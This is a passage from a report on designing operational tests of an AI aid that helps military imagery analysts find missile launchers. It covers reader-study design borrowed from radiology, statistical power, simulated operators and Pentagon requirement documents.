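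The drawback of a trial like MASAI is how long it takes. The first women joined in April 2021, and the final results came nearly five years later. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomized trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results by then. According to Carey, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, so most products reach patients without such a trial, even in the civilian field that has gone furthest. A Pentagon in a hurry to adopt new commercial models would be even less willing to wait.

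### A reader study for imagery analysts

Most of the steps carry over to the launcher aid.

| Step | Radiology | Launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Radiologists from several clinics | Analysts from several units, with normal training |
| Cases | Archived scans, with extra cancers | Archived images of each terrain, with extra launchers |
| Reference standard | Biopsy or later scans | Later images, other sensors, or friendly vehicles in known positions |
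| Control | Reading without the software | Searching by eye or with the present tool |
| Outcome in the field | Interval cancers | Launchers that turn up at sites the analysts had cleared |

Four weeks may not be long enough for analysts to forget an unusual airfield or a site they monitor for their job. Testers could use unfamiliar places, or show each analyst different images of similar sites in the two sessions.

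The last row of the table suggests a military version of the Swedish trial. A unit could randomly assign incoming batches of images to analysts with or without the aid, then check a sample of the sites they cleared against later images. Follow-up would take far less than two years if the satellites passed over again within days. The check would also require any missed launchers to stay put until the later images were taken.

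### Where the design breaks down

Unlike a tumor, an enemy can respond to the software. If he learns that analysts use an aid, he can try new netting, decoys or parking places, so tests on past images can overstate how well the analysts and the aid will do together next month. Testers can have a separate team invent disguises and add fresh examples to every study, but the results will cover only the tricks that team thought of. The American regulation requires manufacturers to describe on the label where their software may fail. Analysts need the same information, but it has to be kept secret because the enemy could use it too.

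Rare targets are a problem in medicine too. Lehman and colleagues' data contained about five cancers per 1,000 screenings. But hospitals screen millions of women and can collect many images of confirmed cancers, whereas only a dozen pictures of a new launcher may exist. Showing analysts many near-copies of those pictures would add little information.

Enrichment also changes how people behave. In VIPER, the proportion of cancers ranged from 11 to 50 percent across parts of the study. As it rose, readers called back more of the women with cancer and more of those without it, while the comparison of areas under the ROC curve hardly changed. Analysts who expect a launcher in every other image will probably report more doubtful shapes than they would on an ordinary day. An enriched study can therefore compare areas fairly but overstate the hit rate in service. Testers can get a more realistic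 false alarm rate by running a second session on unselected images, which every unit has plenty of.

Military testers seldom have anything as reliable as a biopsy. If they rely on a panel of experts instead, they can penalize an aid for outperforming the panel. Suppose a collection contains 100 launchers and the panel misses ten. If the aid helps analysts find six of those ten, the testers will count those six as false alarms. The panel should also work without seeing the AI's answers, or its errors may match the AI's.

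A field trial can overstate analysts' hit rate if nobody checks the sites they cleared. Suppose analysts find 85 of 100 launchers, and five of the other 15 are later found by chance. The unit knows of only 90 launchers, so the hit rate appears to be 94 percent instead of 85. FDA calls this *verification bias*. Checking a random sample of cleared sites corrects it, but uses satellite time that commanders will want for other things.

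A typical reader study also scores individuals, while in service several crew members may review the same image. Breast screening in many countries already uses two independent readers, and sometimes a meeting to settle disagreements. Where the aid enters this process can matter as much as its accuracy. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to the meeting even if both had cleared it. This arrangement did better than the usual two readers, and it kept the AI's mistakes from influencing the radiologists' first judgments. Testers can treat each crew as a single reader, but crews of three require three times as many participants.

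Time pressure is the easiest of these conditions to add. Testers can feed images to analysts at the unit's normal rate, interrupt them and count late reports as misses. FDA warns that people may read differently when they know that no patient's care depends on the answer, and a deadline only partly corrects for this. Scoring every image from 0 to 100 also takes time that an analyst in service would spend searching. Testers could collect ratings in an untimed session to calculate the area under the curve, then run a timed session in which analysts only decide whether to report.

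## How many operators and how many cases

A reader study of the launcher aid can be run correctly and still miss a real difference because too few analysts took part. Planners guard against this by calculating *statistical power*, the probability that a trial detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Power analysis determines how much testing is enough, according to *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), a briefing from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

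### If every decision were independent

Suppose analysts find 80 percent of launchers without the aid and 85 percent with it. If every decision were independent of the others, the number needed in each condition would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5 percent level, which means that if the aid makes no difference, the trial will wrongly find one 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. With hit rates of 0.85 and 0.80, *n* is about 900.

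Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a small gain takes many more decisions. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent takes about 200 decisions per condition on images that contain a launcher, and a rise from 80 to 82 percent takes about 6,000. Testers need a separate calculation, and images without a launcher, for the false alarm rate.

### Why decisions by one analyst are not independent

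Twenty analysts who each judge 45 images make 900 decisions. But a skilled analyst finds most of the 45 launchers and a weak one misses many, so testers learn less about analysts in general from each further image. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between operators. At these hit rates, even a ρ of 0.05 means that analysts' true hit rates have a standard deviation of eight or nine percentage points.

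The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the number of decisions needed. If each analyst makes *m* decisions,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 45 decisions per analyst, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.05 = 3.2, so the 900 decisions are equivalent to only about 280 independent ones. To make up for this, testers need roughly 2,900 decisions per condition. That takes about 65 analysts, or 130 if different people work with and without the aid.

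Showing each analyst more images soon stops helping. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for trials with a limited number of groups. If each analyst counts as a group, the number of analysts per condition must exceed *n* × ρ, here 900 × 0.05 = 45.

| Analysts per condition | Images each | Decisions per condition |
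|---|---|---|
| 45 | No number is enough | – |
| 50 | 177 | 8,850 |
| 65 | 44 | 2,860 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 |

The answer depends heavily on ρ, which testers seldom know in advance. Hemming and colleagues describe a trial meant to raise breastfeeding rates from 40 to 50 percent, with 20 teams of midwives available per condition. Estimates of ρ from similar trials ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. If ρ were 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough, but if it were 0.07, the trial would need at least 27 teams per condition, however many women each team saw.

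Underestimating the intraclass correlation (ρ) reduces power most in trials with few groups. In an example from *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, ρ is 0.01 instead of the planned 0.005, and power falls from 80 to 71 percent with five groups per condition, but only to 78 percent with 20.

### Readers, cases and their interaction

The design effect allows for differences between analysts but not between images. In a reader study everyone may judge the same images, so an unusually easy set would raise every analyst's score at once. If each reader judges every image both with and without the aid, the variance of the measured difference is

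V_C / N_C + V_R / N_R + V_RC / (N_R × N_C)

N_C is the number of cases, here images, and N_R is the number of readers, who may be single analysts or crews. V_C measures how much the aid's benefit varies from image to image, and V_R measures how much it varies from reader to reader. V_RC, the interaction term, covers variation between particular pairings of reader and image, including momentary lapses. Gallas uses a longer version for the area under the ROC curve, with separate terms for images with and without a target.

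More images reduce the case and interaction terms, but only more readers reduce V_R / N_R. Suppose crews gain five points from the aid on average, with a standard deviation of five points between crews, so that V_R is 0.0025, and suppose V_C is 0.05 and V_RC is 0.15. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then as follows.

| Crews | Images per crew | Decisions per condition | Standard error |
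|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 2.0 points |

With four crews, the standard error cannot fall below 2.5 points. Any estimate of how much crews vary is also imprecise with only four, so the 95 percent confidence interval has to extend about 3.2 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. A measured gain of five points would have an interval from −3 to +13. Even with unlimited images, the trial would have only a 29 percent chance of detecting a true five-point gain. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take at least ten crews.

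### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Radiology researchers often plan and analyze reader studies with a model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, write it as

θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

- θ̂_ij is reader *j*'s score in condition *i*, such as a hit rate or an area under the ROC curve.
- μ is the overall average.
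- τ_i is the average effect of the condition, here working with or without the aid.
- R_j is the reader's general skill.
- (τR)_ij is how far this reader's benefit from the aid differs from the average.
- ε_ij is error, which comes from the particular images in the test and from the reader's own inconsistency.

An ordinary analysis of variance treats the errors as independent. In a reader study they are correlated because readers share images, so the model includes three covariances. Cov₁ is for the same reader in different conditions, Cov₂ for different readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different readers in different conditions. With *r* readers, the variance of the difference between the two conditions is

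(2/r) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

where σ²_TR is the variance of (τR)_ij and σ²_ε is the variance of the error. Power increases with d² divided by this quantity, where *d* is the difference that testers want to detect. R_j does not appear because a reader's general skill affects both conditions equally and cancels out, as *Sample size estimation* explains. The error variance and the covariances shrink as testers add images. σ²_TR does not, and it equals half of V_R in the simpler formula.

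A pilot study can supply all the variances and covariances, but *d* should not normally come from the pilot. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because a trial planned around the difference observed in the pilot will have too little power if the true difference is smaller but still large enough to matter.

Their worked example uses a study in which five radiologists judged 114 patients with two kinds of MRI scan, looking for a tear in the aorta. To detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve with 80 percent power, a new study would need these numbers:

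| Readers | Patients |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the conclusion only had to hold for the five radiologists who took part, 126 patients would be enough instead of 213. A program office can't use the smaller number if crews who weren't in the test will use the aid.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a difference is significant. In Hillis and Schartz's analysis of the MRI data, the two areas differ by 0.044, with a p-value of 0.052. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal.) Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, fit smooth curves to the same ratings and get a p-value of 0.13. When they compare hit rates instead, 92 percent against 82 percent, the p-value is 0.02. Testers who choose afterwards could report either a significant difference or none, so they should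 name the measure and the method of analysis before the trial.

Without a pilot study, testers can start from published tables. Obuchowski and Hillis (2011), in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, use data from two large studies to provide tables for aids that may mark several targets in one image. Obuchowski (2000) described her earlier tables as ballpark estimates, and found that four observers are usually too few when observers vary widely. Testers can also estimate σ²_TR from an expert's judgment. If the expert thinks that 95 percent of analysts would gain between −2 and +8 points, σ²_TR is about 0.00033.

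### Getting more from the same people

The most useful change is usually to have every operator work both with and without the aid. Let η be the correlation between decisions that the same operator makes in different sessions. The design effect then becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη. If ρ is 0.05, η is 0.04 and each analyst judges 45 images per session, the design effect drops from 3.2 to 1.4, and the trial needs about 29 analysts in total instead of 130.

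The saving depends on how consistent people are. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues explain in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (2017) that if η equals ρ, the crossover recovers all the precision lost through grouping. If η is zero, a second session with the same analyst is no more informative than a session with a new one. In Hillis and Schartz's MRI example, eight readers who use both scans can replace 20 who each use only one. But analysts may search differently after a week with the aid, so testers should randomize the order. Under the checklist in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, researchers should describe any break between periods and consider such carryover effects.

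Continuous measures, such as ratings or times, can reduce the number of decisions needed. If scores follow a bell curve and about 82 percent of them reach the pass mark, testers who record only passes and failures need roughly twice as many independent decisions to detect a small shift as testers who record the scores themselves. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers with AI had a larger area under the ROC curve and worked faster, but the accuracy of their yes-or-no decisions did not change significantly. A finer measure also does not reduce the variation between crews in how much they benefit.

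*Blocking* means comparing results within groups of similar cases. Testers might group images by terrain and time of day so that the unaided analysts do not get most of the night images. In a *split-plot* design, they also divide the readers into groups and give each group its own images. Gallas reports that four such groups in the VIPER mammography study estimated the area under the curve with a standard error of 0.023 from 3,480 readings. A design in which every reader judged the same images had a standard error of 0.041 from 8,700 readings. The split design included 80 cancers instead of 30, so it suits testers who have plenty of images but little of their analysts' time. Gallas's rule of thumb is that each reader should judge at least 20 cases of each kind and at least three readers should judge each case.

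With a *sequential* design, testers analyze the results in stages and stop early if the answer is clear. They must fix the number of analyses beforehand and use a stricter significance threshold for each, because analyzing the data five times at the usual 5 percent level raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 percent. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) describes a three-phase sequential method that defense testers already use to find the speed at which half of all bullets penetrate armor. For an AI aid, testers could bring in crews in batches and analyze the results after each batch.

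Bayesian methods combine a trial's result with a starting estimate. Suppose earlier evidence suggests a gain of four points with a standard deviation of four, and a small trial finds a gain of five points with a standard error of three. Weighting each by its precision gives a gain of 4.6 points and a 97 percent probability that the aid helps. A skeptic who starts from a gain of zero, with the same standard deviation, gets a gain of 3.2 points and a 91 percent probability. Officials should agree on the starting estimate before the trial and should also see the skeptic's result.

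Developmental tests are one source of earlier evidence. Wojton and colleagues describe how analysts pooled developmental and operational data on the reliability of the Army's ten types of Stryker armored vehicle. Pooling gave more precise estimates, including for types that had not failed during testing. But analysts first need to check whether the equipment, operators, conditions and scoring rules were comparable. When three companies competed to build another Army vehicle, only one met the reliability goal in operational testing, and it had been scoring its developmental tests by the operational definition of a failure.

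The same check would rule out much of the developmental data on an AI aid. Results from engineers who built the display are weak evidence of how ordinary analysts would perform with it. Records of the images the model gets wrong are easier to reuse, as long as the model has not changed.

### Rare, grave errors

Detecting a five-point gain takes hundreds of independent decisions, but showing that a grave error is rare can take thousands. If the error has probability *p* at each opportunity, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on *p* of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

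So if analysts judge 900 images of civilian trucks and never report one as a launcher, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 300. To show that it is below one in 1,000, they would have to judge 3,000 trucks with no mistakes, or about 4,700 with one. If 20 analysts made the 900 decisions and dependence between those decisions gave a design effect of 3.2, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about one in 94.

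Testers need fewer images if they concentrate on situations in which the error is likely. Suppose it happens only when a truck is parked under netting, and one image in 100 shows this. If analysts make no mistakes in 300 independent images of that kind, the error rate for those images is below 1 percent, and the rate across all images is below one in 10,000. Testers would need 30,000 images from an ordinary mix to show the same thing. The shortcut fails if the error also occurs in situations nobody thought to include, or if analysts become unusually careful because they keep seeing netting.

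### The numbers in a real operational test

Few operational tests could include 130 analysts. Helmer and colleagues expected tests of most systems to have tens of participants at best, and the study of Army aviators had 17. A crossover trial with 29 analysts is much more realistic, though still large for a specialist unit.

*Statistical Design*, a chapter of the National Academies' review of the Army's plan for an operational test of the Stryker, shows how few missions a test can include even for a major program. The Army planned 36 missions with the Stryker brigade and 36 with a light infantry brigade for comparison, plus six extra for each. Experts would rate performance from 1 to 8, and the Army wanted to be able to detect an average difference of 0.75.

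The estimated standard deviation of the rating differences, apart from the effects of the planned conditions, was 1.2, so the standard error with 36 missions was 0.20. The Army considered the power sufficient because a difference of 0.75 is more than twice the standard error. It applied the same rule to comparisons based on only 12 missions, where the standard error is 0.35. But a trial misses a true difference of two standard errors about half the time, and 80 percent power requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors. With 12 missions, the power to detect a difference of 0.75 is at most about 58 percent.

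The review panel objected mainly that the Army had not measured the variation in ratings directly. The panel recommended a small pilot study, or at least a calculation of how much variation the plan could tolerate. It also suggested alternating teams between the two systems to even out differences in skill, training and fatigue, but recognized that this might be very difficult to arrange so late.

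The plan for counting casualties had a more serious flaw. The Army calculated that the test had more than 75 percent power to distinguish a casualty rate of 13 percent from one of 10 percent. The panel replied that the calculation might wrongly treat casualties as independent, when a battle that starts badly is likely to produce many of them. With 120 friendly soldiers in each of 36 missions, there are 4,320 potential casualties per system. The power would be about 99 percent if casualties were independent, but about 38 percent if they had an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within missions. At that correlation, by Hemming and colleagues' check, reaching 80 percent power would take at least 89 missions per system, however many soldiers fought in each.

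A test of a planning aid would have the same problem if testers counted every order a staff issued as a separate result. As a compromise for the Stryker, the panel suggested scoring individual skirmishes within a mission if they were relatively independent. Testers can also record which crew and mission each decision came from and use a *mixed-effects model*, which accounts for this grouping. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls this the standard technique for grouped data. It gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but it cannot make up for testing too few crews.

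The panel accepted that tests of complicated, expensive systems rarely have adequate statistical power and that budgets usually determine the size of the test. Officials will therefore often have to decide using a trial that is too small.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

A non-significant result does not show that the aid makes no difference. The four-crew trial's interval, from −3 to +13, includes both some harm and a very large benefit.

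Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval and comparing it with the smallest difference that matters. If the launcher aid is worth fielding only for a gain of at least three points, an interval from +4 to +9 supports fielding it and one from −2 to +2 supports rejecting it. The four-crew interval does not settle the question. They also cite the argument that power calculations add nothing once the interval is known. A supplier therefore cannot strengthen its case by arguing that the trial had only 29 percent power, because the width of the interval already reflects the small number of crews.

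Showing that two results are nearly equal can take more data than showing that they differ. Suppose the team's true hit rate is 85 percent, the AI's is 88 percent and the non-inferiority margin is five points. The team's true shortfall is three points, only two less than the margin. For 80 percent power, testers would need about 4,600 independent decisions from the team and another 4,600 from the AI on different images, five times as many as for the comparison with unaided analysts. Nearly all of the cost would come from collecting the analysts' decisions.

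A statistically significant result from a very small trial may also exaggerate the aid's benefit. With four crews, the measured gain generally has to reach about eight points to be significant. An aid with a true gain of five points will therefore pass mostly when chance inflates the measured gain or makes the crews look unusually alike. An official who approves the aid should expect a smaller benefit in service than the trial showed.

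When the interval leaves the question open, the official should record the trial as inconclusive and use its data to plan one with more crews. If the aid is safe enough to field provisionally, the official could give it to randomly chosen units and compare their results with those of the other units, which would over time add the crews the trial lacked. If a failure could lead to a strike on civilians, units should keep their present method until testers have tried the aid with enough crews.

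## Simulated operators as a supplement to live tests

A program office that cannot get enough crews for a conclusive trial may want to add simulated ones. A *human performance model* is a computer program that predicts how long people will take to do a task, how often they will make mistakes and how hard they will have to work. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), engineers use such models when there are too many possible designs to test each one with people. Military modelers have used them to study the workload of Apache helicopter crews.

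### Task networks and cognitive architectures

A *task network* divides a job into steps. The designer specifies the order of the steps and gives each one a typical time, a chance of error and a rating for mental effort. The US Army's standard tool for this is IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool. IMPRINT can draw the time for each step at random from a range, because people vary, and average the results (Mitchell, 2000, *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools*).

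A *cognitive architecture* is a program with general rules for how people see, remember and decide, which modelers apply to a particular task. In ACT-R, one of the best known, attention moves from one object to the next and memories fade. The strength of a memory is

A = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5))

where tⱼ is the time since the *j*-th occasion on which the person met the fact. The stronger the memory, the better the chance of recalling it. Suppose an analyst sees the launcher aid mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, and has a 90 percent chance of remembering this an hour later. With a plausible setting for randomness in recall, the chance falls to 27 percent after a day and 5 percent after a week. If the analyst had seen ten such mistakes, it would still be about 84 percent after a week.

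The ACT-R and IMPRINT approaches overlap. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that ACT-R modelers have adopted workload methods based on the same theory as IMPRINT's. That theory treats seeing, hearing, thinking and moving as separate, limited capacities.

### From alert to report

The table shows a small task network for an analyst who receives an alert from the launcher aid. The times are invented, but the ratings come from the 0-to-7 scales that Mitchell describes.

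| Step | Average time | Vision | Thinking | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 seconds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Zoom in on the flagged spot | 8 seconds | 5.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Compare it with an older image | 20 seconds | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Decide whether it is a launcher | 20 seconds | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Type and send a report | 100 seconds | 5.9 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

The designer also enters probabilities. Suppose the analyst notices 99 percent of alerts and accepts 95 percent of the correct ones, and so reports 94 percent of the launchers the AI flags. A separate branch covers images without a flag, where the analyst finds 19 percent of the launchers by eye. If the AI flags 88 percent of all launchers, the simulated team reports 85 percent of them all.

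The network also shows when the analyst is busiest. If a radio call comes in during the report, listening raises the rating for thinking from 5.3 to 9.9. IMPRINT's simpler option records this peak without changing the analyst's work. In the advanced option, designers set an overload threshold and choose what the analyst does above it, such as dropping the new task, finishing the report first, interrupting the report, or handing a task to a colleague.

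If half of all alerts lead to a report, each alert takes 100 seconds on average, so an analyst can handle at most 36 an hour. The queueing formula used for the drone operator gives an average wait of about two minutes if 20 alerts an hour arrive at random, and more than eight minutes if 30 do.

### Choosing what to test live

These waiting times are useful because they depend mostly on how long the steps take, which testers can measure with a stopwatch. Six alert rates, five shares of false flags, four crew sizes and three levels of radio traffic make 360 combinations. A computer can run each of them a thousand times, whereas a live trial might cover only eight combinations. Planners could use the simulation to decide to run most live sessions at 20 to 30 alerts an hour, where waits grow quickly, and few below ten.

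Designers can also run a task network before any equipment exists. Mitchell describes a study that modeled the bridge of a Navy destroyer with its existing crew of nine and with three ways of automating the work for a crew of three. Building a mock-up of each would have cost far more.

Mitchell cautions that total workload is on an ordinal scale, so designers should use it to compare peaks within a mission. A score of 40 doesn't mean twice as much work as 20. IMPRINT also had no theoretical basis at the time for how teams share several tasks, which is a serious gap for anyone simulating a whole crew.

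### Reliance on an unfamiliar aid

The simulated team's 85 percent comes from applying the team accuracy formula to rates the designer assumed, so it is not a prediction of joint performance. If the designer had assumed that analysts accept 85 percent of the correct alerts they notice, instead of 95 percent, the simulated team would have found 76 percent of launchers. The aid would then have appeared to make analysts worse, since they find 80 percent unaided.

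For a familiar task, designers can take such rates from past records, but no records exist for a new AI whose errors operators have not yet learned. Experience with an older tool may mislead if the new one fails in different places. Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation had the same weakness, because the researchers chose the rule for trust themselves.

A cognitive architecture could in principle predict how analysts' reliance on the AI changes as they see it make mistakes. But the modelers would need to know which mistakes the AI makes, which of them analysts notice, and whether an analyst who remembers the AI's mistake about a fuel truck will also doubt it when it flags a crane. They may be able to learn this for an AI that always fails in fog, but it is much harder for one whose errors have no obvious pattern, which is probably the kind that most needs a live trial.

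### Comparisons with live operators

Mitchell reports an early check of IMPRINT against two experiments at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The tool's workload predictions correlated with participants' own ratings, and it predicted the same differences between conditions that the performance measures showed. Mitchell concludes that this proved the tool valid for individual operators, but the analysis was preliminary and the report gives no correlation figure to show how close the match was.

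A more recent comparison went badly. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied six pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company, as they supervised simulated drones. The researchers had already adapted IMPRINT, which normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. Their version used

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where *a* is the workload from one drone and *n* is the number in flight. Going from 29 drones to 76 then raises the workload of monitoring them by 18 percent, not 160 percent. They compared the predictions with estimates from wearable sensors that recorded heart rate, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. A score of 60 or more means overload.

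| | Predicted, about 29 drones | Sensors, about 29 drones | Predicted, about 76 drones | Sensors, about 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hour | 78 | 29 | 92 | 29 |
| Routine flying | 65–68 | 25–34 | 80–83 | 28–31 |
| Two crewed aircraft nearby | 102 | 26–28 | 119 | 27 |

IMPRINT predicted overload in every condition, but the sensors showed none. Its ranking was also wrong, which matters more because the tool is meant for relative comparisons. It treated two crewed aircraft as two separate jobs and rated that task as by far the hardest, but the pilots' estimated workload was no higher than in routine flying. A force that relied on these predictions might have given each pilot far fewer drones than the pilot could handle.

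Six pilots are too few to debunk the theory that more drones harm performance, as Adams and colleagues claim to have done. The sensor figures are also an algorithm's estimates of effort, not direct measurements. Researchers sometimes train such algorithms on IMPRINT's own output, which *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) calls "pseudo ground truth", so the sensors may not be a fully independent check of its predictions. The predicted 119 is above the top of the sensors' 100-point scale, which suggests that the two scales do not match exactly.

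Both studies tested predictions of workload, but not whether a model could predict how often people accept an AI's wrong answers. They therefore provide no support for using simulated operators to estimate joint performance.

### Language models as simulated participants

A language model can play an operator without anyone specifying each step, which makes it an attractive substitute. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes EMHAT, a research program that uses generative AI to create "digital twins", software imitations of different kinds of human teammate. Researchers measure how well teams of twins and AI complete tasks that resemble military ones. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports about 700 simulated runs in the program's first phase, in settings such as search and rescue. Each run had two twins and one AI agent.

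Seven hundred runs with digital twins of human operators give a precise average for the twins. But if the twins trust the AI more than people would, another 7,000 runs will make the average more precise without correcting that error. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used twins to study how trust develops in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, but their work is preliminary.

Evidence from civilian tasks is mostly discouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o playing a participant. They found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people's behavior accurately. A newer model might do better, though greater ability could also make it worse at imitating a tired analyst's mistakes.

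Training on human data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then diverged from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. An image analyst's work depends on similar distinctions, such as whether an order says to report "confirmed" or "possible" launchers.

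The most relevant evidence for acceptance testing is *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared simulated and human users of AI agents. More of the failures came from the user when real people took part, because they were ambiguous, misunderstood things or followed instructions only partly. Simulated users seemed to follow instructions more precisely, and more of the failures came from the agent. A trial with simulated operators like these could miss the operator mistakes it was meant to find.

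Results can also depend on which language model simulates the participant. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes research in which different models gave significantly different responses when given the same written description of a participant. Only one model reproduced the expected finding that the wording of a choice sways economists less than laypeople. Other researchers adjust their simulated people until they match the results of eight classic experiments, but no such benchmark exists for analysts with a new aid.

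*UnexpectedParrots* recommends the more modest use of trying out an experiment on language models before giving it to people. A test agency could do this to find confusing instructions or a scenario with an unintended shortcut. Mistakes by the simulated analysts would do little harm, because the results would still come from real analysts.

### What would have to be shown

By law, a major weapon program cannot pass operational testing on simulation alone. The Department of Defense's binding manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers any simulation, such as a digital twin, that supplies results in place of required live data. *Verification* checks that the developers built the simulation as they intended, and *validation* checks that it matches the real world closely enough. *Accreditation* is the official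 certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

The service's operational test agency accredits simulations for operational tests and must set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) adds that a simulation needs accreditation again for each new purpose. For example, an IMPRINT model accredited for deciding how many analysts a shift needs would have to be accredited again before testers could use it to estimate the analysts' hit rate.

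Two of the binding manual's rules are especially hard to satisfy with simulated operators. Testers may not validate a simulation with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. Developers of language models seldom disclose all their training data, so testers would need new, unpublished results from live analysts. Under the manual, a lack of live data may also prevent accreditation, and a program with a new aid lacks live data on reliance.

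The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI tells testers to focus validation on how faithfully a simulated environment represents the system's performance and the surroundings, but does not mention how faithfully it represents the operators. A test agency should add its own requirement to validate the simulated operators.

A simulated team can match the real team's overall score in one condition and miss it in another. Suppose real analysts wrongly reject 6 percent of the AI's right answers and correct 19 percent of its errors, while simulated analysts reject 9 percent and correct 42 percent. With an AI that finds 88 percent of launchers, both teams find 85 percent, so the simulation looks accurate. If new camouflage netting cuts the AI's hit rate to 60 percent, the real team finds 64 percent and the simulated one 71 percent. Testers should therefore compare the two rates separately,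 in each condition where they plan to use the simulation. Modelers should submit their predictions before the live results exist.

A program would need about 160 independent live decisions on launchers that the AI missed to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the simulated correction rate is within ten points of the real one, assuming the two rates are equal. In an ordinary mix of images, getting that many misses would take about 1,350 images with launchers. Validating a simulation of reliance could easily cost as much as the trial it was supposed to replace, so the simulation would save money only if the program could then use it for many further conditions.

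Testers can also use an imperfect simulation to make live results more precise. They could run simulated analysts on several thousand images and live analysts on a random 500 of them, then correct the simulated hit rate by the average difference on those 500. On average, this removes the simulation's bias. If simulated and live results correlate at *r* from image to image, the best version of the method reduces the number of live decisions needed by up to a fraction *r*². That is at most a quarter for a correlation of 0.5, and 4 percent for 0.2. The method does not reduce the number of crews needed, because testers can measure how much crews differ only by testing real ones.

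## How to write the requirement

Simulated analysts cannot yet replace real ones, so a program office has to bring crews together for its trial. It should write down what result counts as a pass before they arrive. American programs do this across three documents. In the *capability document*, the armed service describes what its units need. In the *test plan*, testers explain how they will find out whether the units have it. The *contract* lists what the supplier must deliver.

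The documents can easily conflict. If the capability document requires analysts to find more launchers, and the contract requires an algorithm that finds 86 percent of them, the supplier can earn full payment for an aid that fails its trial.

Most of a joint requirement already has a place in the test plan. The Department of Defense's binding manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the plan to list the users' performance requirements, the units that will supply operators, and those operators' training. The plan must also give the sample size of each test and, where appropriate, its statistical power. But testers take the pass mark from the capability document, whose thresholds the plan includes, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*. If the capability document has no joint threshold, the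 test plan will probably not have one either.

### The new requirements process

For 22 years, the services' requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), run by the Joint Staff. On August 20, 2025, the Secretary of Defense and his deputy ordered the department to end it within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. In their memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, they also told the council of senior officers to stop validating the services' own requirement documents, as far as the law allows.

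Defense Acquisition University lists the replacement, the Joint Forces Requirement Process, under January 15, 2026. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported later that month that the process was formally in force and tied requirements more closely to funding.

The council now ranks "Key Operational Problems" each year. A new board analyzes some of them, advises programs and recommends funding. Joint documents will therefore mostly describe problems, and the services will write the requirements for particular systems. For example, a joint document might state that the force cannot find mobile launchers quickly enough, and a service would then decide how many launchers its analysts must find.

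A service can now adopt a joint human-machine threshold without asking the other services, or leave one out without having to explain why to the council.

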